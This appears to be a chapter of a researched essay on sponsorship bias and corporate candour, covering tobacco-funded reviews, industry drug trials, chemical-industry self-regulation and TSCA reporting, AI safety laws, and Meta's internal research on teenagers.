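The tobacco, oil and chemical archives cover only a few companies, most of which were sued. To check more generally whether company-funded studies favor the funder, researchers collect many studies of one question, group them by who paid, and count how often each group reached results or conclusions that suit the company. They then adjust for other differences between the groups, such as how carefully the scientists worked. If the company-funded studies still favor the company more often, this tendency is called sponsorship bias.

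### Reviews of passive smoking

In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, of the University of California, examined review articles on whether secondhand smoke harms health. A review article summarises existing studies, so authors writing at the same time had access to much the same evidence. Barnes and Bero found 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995, and BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the counts.

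| Authors of the review | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Did not conclude this | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ties to the tobacco industry | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Had no such ties | 10 | 65 | 75 |

Two common measures of the gap are the risk ratio, which divides one group's percentage by the other's, and the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds by the other's. A group's odds are the number of its reviews that reached the conclusion divided by the number that didn't.

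risk ratio = (29 ÷ 31) ÷ (10 ÷ 75) = about 7

odds ratio = (29 ÷ 2) ÷ (10 ÷ 65) = about 94

The BMJ reported that authors with tobacco industry ties were "88 times more likely" to call passive smoking harmless, but 88 was an odds ratio, and they were about seven times as likely. People often confuse odds ratios with ratios of probabilities. The two are close when an outcome is rare and far apart when it is common, as this conclusion was among the industry's authors.

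Researchers put up with odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual way to adjust a yes-or-no outcome for several factors at once, produces them. Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, whether it was peer reviewed, which diseases it covered and when it came out. Bero reports in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* that the odds ratio for industry ties was still 88.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477. The interval is so wide because only two reviews by authors with ties did not reach the industry's conclusion. A third would have lowered the unadjusted odds ratio from 94 to about 61. Still, even the bottom of the interval is a very large effect.

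None of the other factors made a detectable difference. But the interval for quality was so wide, from below 0.1 to 67.5, that the data could hardly have shown an effect even if there was one.

In 1995, a review by an industry author that found passive smoking harmless was very weak evidence, since nearly all reviews by industry authors reached that conclusion. One that found harm would have been much stronger evidence. But three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not easily tell whether a review came from the industry.

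### Trials of drugs and medical devices

The tobacco industry may be an extreme case, because it was defending a product that kills many of its users. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covers more ordinary companies. It combines 75 papers that had each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. Those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

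| What the sponsored studies had more or less often | Papers | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

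If 60 out of 100 independent trials favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 out of 100 company trials would. That is a real difference, but much smaller than the sevenfold gap in the passive-smoking reviews.

The row on harms is the most relevant to a company's research on the dangers of its own products, but it has the weakest evidence. That evidence comes from four papers, Cochrane rated it as very low quality, and the interval allows for a large bias in either direction. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the drug statistics about how companies report benefits, but very little about how they report harms.

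Lundh and colleagues found that company trials were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. They found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups and how many they lost track of. They concluded that the bias comes from something those checks don't measure. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, still relies on their figures.

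A smaller study can be consistent with the Cochrane average even if its result is not statistically significant. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* examined hand surgery trials and found no statistically significant effect of funding. The main result was positive in 46.9% of industry-funded trials and 37.3% of unfunded ones. The resulting risk ratio of 1.26 is almost exactly the Cochrane figure, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

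Odds ratios can also mislead by making a difference look larger than it is. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only 1.15.

### Whether companies simply back better products

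A company might get better results because it tests better drugs. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites an estimate that the median industry-funded phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval, costs $21.4 million. A sensible company wouldn't spend that much on a drug it expects to fail, whereas a university may well test a drug that is unlikely to work. Company trials would then succeed more often even if everyone involved were honest.

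The company's trials may also be better. In *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies*, Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt discuss a survey of trials in three major medical journals, which found that industry-funded trials were more likely to be blinded and to post their results on a public register. The title is surely right if it means that readers should look at what a trial did as well as who paid for it.

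The objection can't explain the passive-smoking reviews, because their authors weren't choosing a product to test. It also doesn't explain the last row of the Cochrane table. A better drug should improve both the results and the conclusions, but in the company studies the conclusions matched the results less often.

The best way to test the objection is to compare trials of the same treatment with each other. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight studies that had done this, covering 2,725 trials. Their measure is a ratio of odds ratios:

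ratio = treatment's odds ratio in company-funded trials ÷ its odds ratio in other trials

A ratio below 1 means the company trials made the treatment look better. For example, if independent trials find that a drug multiplies the odds of death by 0.80, a ratio of 0.88 means company trials find that it multiplies them by about 0.70.

Overall the ratio was 0.95, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.06, so the effect of funding could be zero. In studies that considered only whether a company had paid, the ratio was 1.06, again with no clear bias. But in studies that considered whether the funder could influence the trial, it was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, but they still asked for confirmation.

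*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a related project by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, gives a less reassuring figure for company funding in general. It assembled data on 4,936 trials and, using about a fifth of them, reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). This suggests a bias among trials of the same treatment, though it doesn't show whether the funder's influence over a trial makes a difference. Better products therefore probably explain only part of the Cochrane gap.

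If the split between funding and influence holds up, control matters more than money. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* also suggests this, reporting positive results in 81% of trials where the funder owned the data and the right to publish, and in 63% where it did not. With only 82 trials, that gap could be due to chance. But if control is the problem, a company's in-house research on its own products deserves more suspicion than university research it funds, because the company controls every step.

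### How a well-run study can still favour its sponsor

A trial's result depends on what it compares the product with. Suppose a new drug and an old one each help 50% of patients, and a placebo helps 30%. Flawless trials would show that the new drug works better than the placebo but no better than the old drug. The survey that Lima and colleagues discuss found that industry-funded trials used placebos more often.

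The choice of outcome matters in the same way. A drug may lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, so a trial that measures only cholesterol can be accurate without showing whether the drug prevents them. In research on harm, a company can measure exposure rather than illness. The Center for Indoor Air Research, which the tobacco companies set up in 1988, often did this. Bero reports that 70% of its projects reviewed by outside scientists concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of the projects that tobacco executives approved themselves did deal with second-hand smoke, but most of these measured how much of it people breathed rather than what it did to them. The companies could then use the data to argue that bystanders breathed too little smoke to be hurt.

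Bias sometimes enters during the analysis. In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. The tobacco industry objected that some of the study's supposed non-smokers were smokers, and it paid for a study in Japan to prove it. An American law firm managed the project, and the industry's consultant eventually published the results as sole author. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese investigators, had not known about the publication but had kept the original data. He reported that the published analysis had left out data that did not support the industry's objection, and that the full data changed the conclusion. Because the paper acknowledged tobacco funding, a statistical comparison of company-funded and independent studies would have classified it correctly, but a reviewer using a quality checklist could not have found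 the missing data.

Companies can also leave whole studies unpublished. Suppose a company runs ten trials, five of them favourable, and publishes the five favourable ones and two others. Then 71% of the published trials are favourable, compared with 50% of all the trials, even though each published trial may be excellent. Selective publication may be the main reason company-funded trials report more favourable results in some areas of medicine. Oostrom, who studied drug trials, told Drug Discovery News (*Sponsorship effect*) that trial design explained little of manufacturers' better results. When Oostrom added unpublished trials to the analysis, most of the difference disappeared.

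Companies sometimes report their results more often than other researchers do. *Phase IV Drug Trials With a Canadian Site* compared 864 completed trials of drugs already on the market and found that the industry-funded ones were significantly more likely to have reported results. All of these trials were on a public register, where outsiders can see which results are missing, and this may have encouraged companies to report theirs.

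Tobacco companies faced nothing of the kind when they tested additives meant to hide or reduce second-hand smoke. According to Bero, some of the additives increased the output of carbon monoxide or of carcinogens such as benzo(a)pyrene, and the companies published almost none of this research. Without leaks and lawsuits, nobody outside the companies would have known the research existed. Statistical comparisons also miss any unregistered study that a company abandons or keeps to itself, including Meta's halted study of people who stopped using its platforms.

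### Paying scientists who already agree

A company can bias a field's findings without influencing any individual study. Scientists disagree in good faith about methods, and some methods find harm more often than others. If a company funds only scientists whose methods tend to produce reassuring answers, those scientists will publish more, and the literature will become more reassuring. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) cites Holman and Bruner's *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) for this idea.

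In a hypothetical field of 100 scientists, half use a method that finds harm in 70% of studies and half use one that finds it in 30%. Each scientist publishes one study a year, so 50 of the 100 studies find harm. A company then gives grants to everyone in the second group, which allows each of them to publish three studies a year. The field now produces 200 studies a year, of which 80 find harm, so the share finding harm falls from 50% to 40%. The company-funded studies find harm 30% of the time and the others 70% of the time, even though no scientist has changed methods or misreported a result.

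That makes it hard to infer a company's motive from a statistical tilt in its findings. The company in the example may have chosen those scientists cynically, or its research managers may sincerely think the scientists' method is better. The published results would be the same either way, so counting papers can't show which is true. The company's own files might, as they did for the tobacco industry's special projects.

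### Ties to social media companies

Social media companies have unusual influence over research on their products because they own the data and only they can run experiments on a whole platform. To study the extent of this influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues collected 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They then searched public records for ties between the papers' 1,210 authors and Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted a tie if an author had worked for a company, received money from it or collaborated with its staff within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

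Ties existed in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have discovered them from only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

These figures use a broad definition of industry ties. One earlier paper written with a Google employee counts, even if the new paper is about another company's platform, so the figures don't mean that industry paid for half of this research. But public records also miss many ties. When the team checked journal editors' CVs, it found that public data had revealed only 14% of the years in which a company funded them. Such ties are ordinary, and the team declares one itself: two of its members work at a university centre that has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

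The ties are also concentrated, as one would expect if companies pick particular scientists and stay with them. Only 21% of authors had any. When the team added up the years each author had spent funded by or collaborating with each company, the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the total. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. These prominent researchers also judge other people's work, and editors with ties handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor. Counting authors, editors and reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had some link to industry, but the reviewers' part of that estimate is based on only 82 people who had agreed to be named.

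Unlike the Cochrane review, this analysis compares the papers' topics, not their findings. Ties were more common than average in research on why people share false news, and less common in research on how platforms themselves shape what spreads. This is what we would expect if companies preferred questions about their users' choices to questions about their own designs. But ties were about average in papers on mental health, which is probably the subject the companies have been criticized for most. The data also can't show whether company money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who already preferred those subjects.

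### What AI companies choose to study

Strauss, Moure and colleagues made a similar comparison for AI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an AI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into categories. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

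The companies' safety work increasingly focused on training models to behave as intended and testing them, both before release. Most research on bias, meaning unjustified differences in how a model treats groups of people, came from universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with eight risky uses and problems. These topics together accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The table shows five of the eight, with percentages calculated from the researchers' counts.

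| Subject | Company papers, out of 1,527 | University papers, out of 3,578 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Influence on behaviour, such as flattery or persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Errors, such as invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |

Strauss and colleagues say the companies severely neglected the risks of AI in use, but by these numbers nearly everyone did. Companies gave a much smaller share of their papers than universities did to medicine and misinformation, the same share to influence over behaviour, and twice the share to errors. They also devoted more of their generative AI research to safety and reliability overall, 16% compared with 12% at universities.

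Companies are best placed to study how AI is used, because only they can see how millions of people use their chatbots. Universities therefore have a better excuse for gaps in this research. None of the papers on influence over behaviour, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Keyword searches of titles and abstracts can miss relevant papers. A paper on suicidal users would match none of the listed words unless it also mentioned a listed topic, such as persuasion or clinicians. The data also stop in March 2025, before OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress, and they leave out the safety reports that companies issue with new models.

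Strauss and colleagues blame the emphasis on work before release partly on commercial incentives and partly on a belief, common in AI companies, that future models could cause a catastrophe. Either motive would lead a company to publish much the same papers, but the two differ greatly in what they imply about whether it cares. A company that avoids studying addiction because the answer might hurt sales is protecting its profits, while one that puts its researchers on catastrophic risk because it expects millions of deaths is showing a kind of concern, even if it has its priorities wrong.

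The list also can't show a third company, which studies how its chatbot affects lonely users but never publishes what it learns. Strauss and colleagues found signs that published AI research fell generally between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. As companies publish less, it becomes harder to tell from their papers whether they have stopped looking for harm or only stopped reporting it.

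## What happened when industries regulated themselves or had to report

A change in the rules can sometimes reveal a company's motives in a way that published papers can't. If a company hands over an alarming study only when a new law changes the rules, something other than the danger prompted it, since the study was just as alarming before the law.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. In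 October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care and made it compulsory for members.

The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but it set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

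Outsiders could still check the results, because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic releases each year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. King and Lenox used its figures for 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, about a third of which belonged to members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

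Large companies, well-known companies and companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. After 1990, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. But companies whose plants were hardest to clean may have chosen to join to get help. King and Lenox therefore ran a second analysis that in effect compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. This analysis found no statistically significant difference, but so few companies had joined or left that it was unlikely to detect one. King and Lenox were fairly confident that the programme had not sped up improvement, but less sure that it had slowed improvement down.

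The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise both its cleaner plants and its membership. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that the improvement came mainly from public pressure and more efficient production.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt better with the fact that companies chose whether to join. Suppose regulators in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. The Louisiana plant's membership doesn't depend on how easy that plant is to clean, so it is a fairer test of the programme. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant. For companies with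 a single plant, the economists relied partly on whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the programme existed.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of that decline. The size of this effect is uncertain. An earlier version with fewer plants, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that the effect on pollution per employee was between a 2% cut and a 12% increase. Neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

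King and Lenox suggest that membership of a respected programme could make things worse. A member company looks much like all the others, so activists and regulators may leave it alone, which allows it to relax its efforts. This form of pre-emption works best for the companies with the most to hide.

Responsible Care did better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. When the study instead matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

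The same companies therefore seem to have prevented explosions and neglected emissions. A company that cared about its neighbours would want to reduce both, but an explosion also wrecks the company's own plant and damages its competitors' reputations, which gives them reason to help prevent it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. The pattern fits firms protecting their property and shared reputation, although some managers may also have cared about their neighbours.

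### Whether outside certification helped

The industry responded to this research by saying that Responsible Care had changed. In 2002 an industry representative, Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes. From 2005, members had to get certificates from outside auditors. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that successful programmes often use outsiders to check compliance, and that a federal report credited King and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

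Later evidence doesn't support that hopeful view. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had, on average, no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. These studies could have missed a small benefit. But the auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, and even a company with an excellent system can set modest goals.

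The American nuclear industry's self-regulation seems to have worked better. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to inspect its own plants. The industry had few companies, and they hardly competed with each other. The institute also twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. A nuclear company that obeyed the institute may have been responding to the threat of being reported, so its good record is not much evidence of concern either.

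### The duty to report chemical risks

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the 1976 chemical safety law that DuPont helped to draft, is a more direct test of candour. It requires any company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk. A significant increase in tumours or birth defects among test animals is normally enough, even if it doesn't prove the risk.

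The duty covers only information a company already has, and the EPA's *Notification of Substantial Risk of Injury to Health and the Environment* says that companies need not search for more. A separate part of the law lets the agency order tests, but *Toxic Substances* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that since 1976 the EPA had received results for only 22 of the more than 60,000 chemicals in commercial use. GAO's later report *Chemical Regulation* said that companies generally did not test new chemicals voluntarily before submitting them for review. Wagner's argument about liability would predict this, since a company without a study has nothing to report.

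By 1991 the EPA had found in several enforcement cases that companies were explaining away results they should have reported. A company would weigh an animal study that showed harm against everything else it knew about the chemical, decide that the overall risk was small, and not report the study. Some companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, which the agency denied. They also complained that very high penalties discouraged them from checking their old files.

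EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (February 1991) offered companies a deal. A company that searched its files would pay $15,000 for each late study of effects on people and $6,000 for any other late study, up to a total of $1 million. A company that sent in only animal studies would reach that limit with the 167th and pay nothing more for the rest. The EPA warned that it would actively pursue companies that did not take part.

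The EPA counted 16,063 initial submissions under section 8(e) between January 1977 and June 2005. Nearly two thirds of them, about 10,500, came from this one programme. The 123 companies that took part submitted an average of about 85 each.

The surge shows that companies had kept a great many relevant studies to themselves, but not that they had deliberately hidden 10,500 dangers. Some had probably misunderstood a vague standard, and the deal also encouraged them to send in too much. Sending a doubtful study cost a company at most $15,000, and nothing once it had reached the limit. If the company left out a study and the EPA later found that it was reportable, the EPA could still impose its ordinary penalties, which could be far higher.

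Motives are harder to infer from the surge. Some companies may have honestly misread the rule and searched their files once the EPA explained it, while others may have knowingly held back alarming studies until the penalties for confessing fell. The totals don't show how many companies were in each group. It is fair to conclude that fear of penalties had kept at least some studies in the files, as the companies themselves had hinted.

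Over-reporting is less of a problem in a similar case involving nitrates, because a factory had either reported its releases or not. According to EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results*, nearly 600 companies agreed to audit their plants and pay penalties totalling $1.4 million, or about $2,300 each. Reporting rose from 60% to 98%, and the audits found 420 million pounds of unreported nitrates. Many of these companies may not have known the rule.

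A limit on liability could greatly reduce what a single company owed. After the EPA charged Hewlett-Packard with other violations in 1998, the company agreed to audit its facilities, with its liability for the whole audit limited to $600,000. The audit produced nine substantial-risk reports. EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* describes each as a case that would have been worth a million dollars without the limit.

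Companies' actions after reporting are better evidence of concern than the reports themselves. Many told the EPA that they had warned workers and customers, changed labels, altered their manufacturing, or stopped making or using a chemical. The agency relied on the companies' own accounts and did not give numbers, so we can't tell how common these changes were.

### DuPont's penalty

DuPont's later settlement over PFOA shows that a company may withhold information even when it could report it late for a small payment. According to EPA (2005), seven of the eight violations DuPont settled in 2005 were failures to report under section 8(e). They involved information about human health, contamination and animal studies that DuPont had obtained between 1981 and 2004. It could have reported the oldest of this information in the early 1990s by paying no more than $15,000 a study. Instead it paid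 a $10.25 million fine, then the largest civil administrative penalty in the EPA's history. DuPont did not admit any guilt or liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

A possible explanation is that the EPA's penalties were never DuPont's main worry. A report could also have led to lawsuits, regulation and the loss of a very profitable product, and the 1991 deal didn't protect the company from any of those. In the settlement, DuPont agreed to spend $5 million on research into whether nine of its other products break down into PFOA, with advice from a panel of independent scientists, some of them nominated by the public. This research isn't evidence either way about whether DuPont cared, since the company agreed to it in exchange for a smaller fine.

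What a company reports to a regulator also may not reach the public. The Intercept (2021) reported that the EPA had stopped posting substantial-risk reports online during the first Trump administration. Close observers of the industry thought the likely reason was pressure from chemical companies, which had objected that naming their compounds violated their intellectual property rights.

### Protecting those who report on themselves

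A company that audits itself makes a list of its own failings, which an employee may leak or an injured person's lawyer may obtain through discovery. Regulators may also punish the company for those failings, but they can reduce that risk by promising lighter punishment. In April 1995 the EPA announced an interim policy of reducing civil penalties and not recommending criminal prosecution for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations of environmental law.

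Some companies that used this policy said they would have disclosed the violations without it, but they gave very different reasons (EPA, 2014). One cited a corporate culture of doing right. Another was being sold, and checks before the sale had revealed the violation. A third thought disclosure would help with a permit. The companies were answering their regulator, so the nobler reasons deserve some doubt.

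Aviation has a similar bargain for individuals. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

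American health care relies more on secrecy. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, lawyers usually cannot obtain the analyses of errors that hospitals prepare for specialised safety organisations. Patients can still use their medical records to find out what happened in their own operations, but it is much harder for them to find out that the hospital had already studied the same mistake in earlier ones.

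Companies have asked American courts for a broader protection, a privilege for "self-critical analysis", and the courts have disagreed about whether to grant it. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to let a dead patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings that had reviewed the death, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other frankly if they feared a lawsuit. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered the company to give an injured seaman the minutes of a ship's safety committee. It reasoned that companies already have plenty of reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including the wish to avoid accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

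The argument for a privilege for self-criticism is strongest where people would otherwise write nothing down. The tobacco files are a good argument against it. A general privilege would have made it easier for Brown and Williamson's lawyers to keep research out of court, and many of the documents that exposed the industry might still be secret.

Where reducing the punishment is enough to get companies to report their findings, it seems better than keeping those findings secret. The companies that took part in the 1991 programme handed over thousands of studies, even though the EPA made the studies public unless a company could justify confidentiality. A limit on fines may not be enough when a company fears lawsuits much more than it fears the regulator, as DuPont's silence suggests. Even then, a court could bar plaintiffs from using a disclosed study as proof of negligence while still letting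 people who might be exposed to the chemical see it.

### What AI laws require

Recent AI laws combine duties to test, disclose and tell the truth in different proportions. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws apply mainly to large developers of the most capable models. Among providers of general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act places the heaviest duties on those whose models it classes as posing "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a detailed way to show that they comply.

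| Rule | Research | Disclosure | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Assessments of catastrophic risk, by methods the company sets out in its own safety framework | The framework and a report on each new model to the public; serious incidents to the state | Banned if materially false or misleading, unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same, with incidents due within 72 hours | Banned, with fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
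| EU AI Act | Model evaluations, including attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and assessment of systemic risks | Mainly to regulators, including serious incidents | Fines for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| EU code of practice | More detailed testing, for companies that sign | Frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, with some public summaries | No penalties of its own |

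The European law most clearly requires research, because companies must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. The American laws mostly require companies to describe their own methods, follow them and report the results. This resembles Responsible Care, in which each company chose its own goals, except that California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it breaks its published commitments. A company could still write an undemanding framework, follow it and report on it truthfully.

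SB 53 also covers only some kinds of harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Users who become suicidal one at a time fall outside that definition, however many there are, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to estimate their number or publish the estimate. The EU's code comes closer to covering them because it lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. But the code addresses large-scale manipulation, and a chatbot can harm a lonely user without manipulating them.

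## Meta's research on its users and the court cases built on it

No American law required Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to study whether its apps harm teenagers, but the company, called Facebook until October 2021, did so for years. When American states sued Meta over harm to children, they relied heavily on that research, which they had obtained through discovery, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

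### Social scientists on the payroll

In December 2017, Facebook researchers David Ginsberg and Moira Burke discussed on the company's website whether time on social media is bad for people. They wrote that Facebook employed social psychologists and sociologists to study well-being, and conceded that people who scroll passively often feel worse afterwards.

Facebook already knew that publishing research could hurt it. In 2014 one of its data scientists and two academics reported an experiment that had altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users for a week to see whether moods spread between people. The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that nobody had asked the users' permission. If Facebook had kept the experiment to itself, it would probably have escaped the criticism.

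In early 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes per daily user. A company that cared only about keeping its customers might have made the same change. Although it seemed to sacrifice attention that Facebook sells to advertisers, Zuckerberg expected it to strengthen the business in the long run.

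### The documents Frances Haugen copied

Frances Haugen, a product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research and messages before leaving Facebook in 2021. She gave them to regulators, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The *Journal* began publishing stories about them that September, and she testified to the Senate in October.

The most famous document was a slide from 2019 that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already said they had such issues. It added that the survey had asked about 11 other problems, such as loneliness and anxiety, and that for each one, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the leaked studies had as few as 40 participants.

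The correction is fair and important. If 30% of girls had body image issues (an invented figure), one in three of those would be 10% of all girls, which would still be millions of people. Surveys like this also record what teenagers believe causes their feelings, and teenagers may overestimate or underestimate the product's effect.

The slides are therefore better evidence of how Facebook handled its findings than of how much harm Instagram does. Facebook had not published the survey. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg saying publicly in 2021 that, overall, the research the company had seen was that using social apps to connect with people "can have positive mental health benefits". The survey roughly supported this on 11 of the 12 problems. The exception was body image among girls,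 and parents of girls with body image issues would have wanted to know about it.

Instagram tested hiding the number of likes on posts, under the name Project Daisy, and saw no change in overall well-being. In another leaked document, a presentation to Zuckerberg, staff nevertheless wrote that the press and parents would take a launch as "a strong positive indication that Facebook cares about its users". Instagram made hidden likes optional in 2021. The staff may have cared a great deal about users, but here they were recommending a safety feature for its effect on the company's image after their own test had found no benefit.

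### Project Mercury

Facebook also tried a deactivation study, a stronger method than asking teenagers what they thought. In such a study, researchers ask some people to stop using a product and compare them with people who keep using it. If the people who stop are chosen at random, a difference between the groups is evidence of the product's effect on people.

In 2019 and 2020 Facebook's scientists worked on such a study, called Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. The public learned of it in November 2025 from filings by American school districts that were suing Meta and other platforms. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents reported that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. The districts allege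 that Meta then stopped further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result.

The filings also quote employees who disagreed. One researcher wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to The American Bazaar. Legal Reader reports that another asked how it would look if the company didn't publish bad results and they leaked, and compared this to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful. The districts also say that Meta "lied to Congress about what it knew".

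Meta replies that it stopped the project because the method was flawed and the results were inconclusive. No court has decided who is right. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose the quotations from Meta's documents. Their claim that Meta stopped the work because it disliked the results is an inference.

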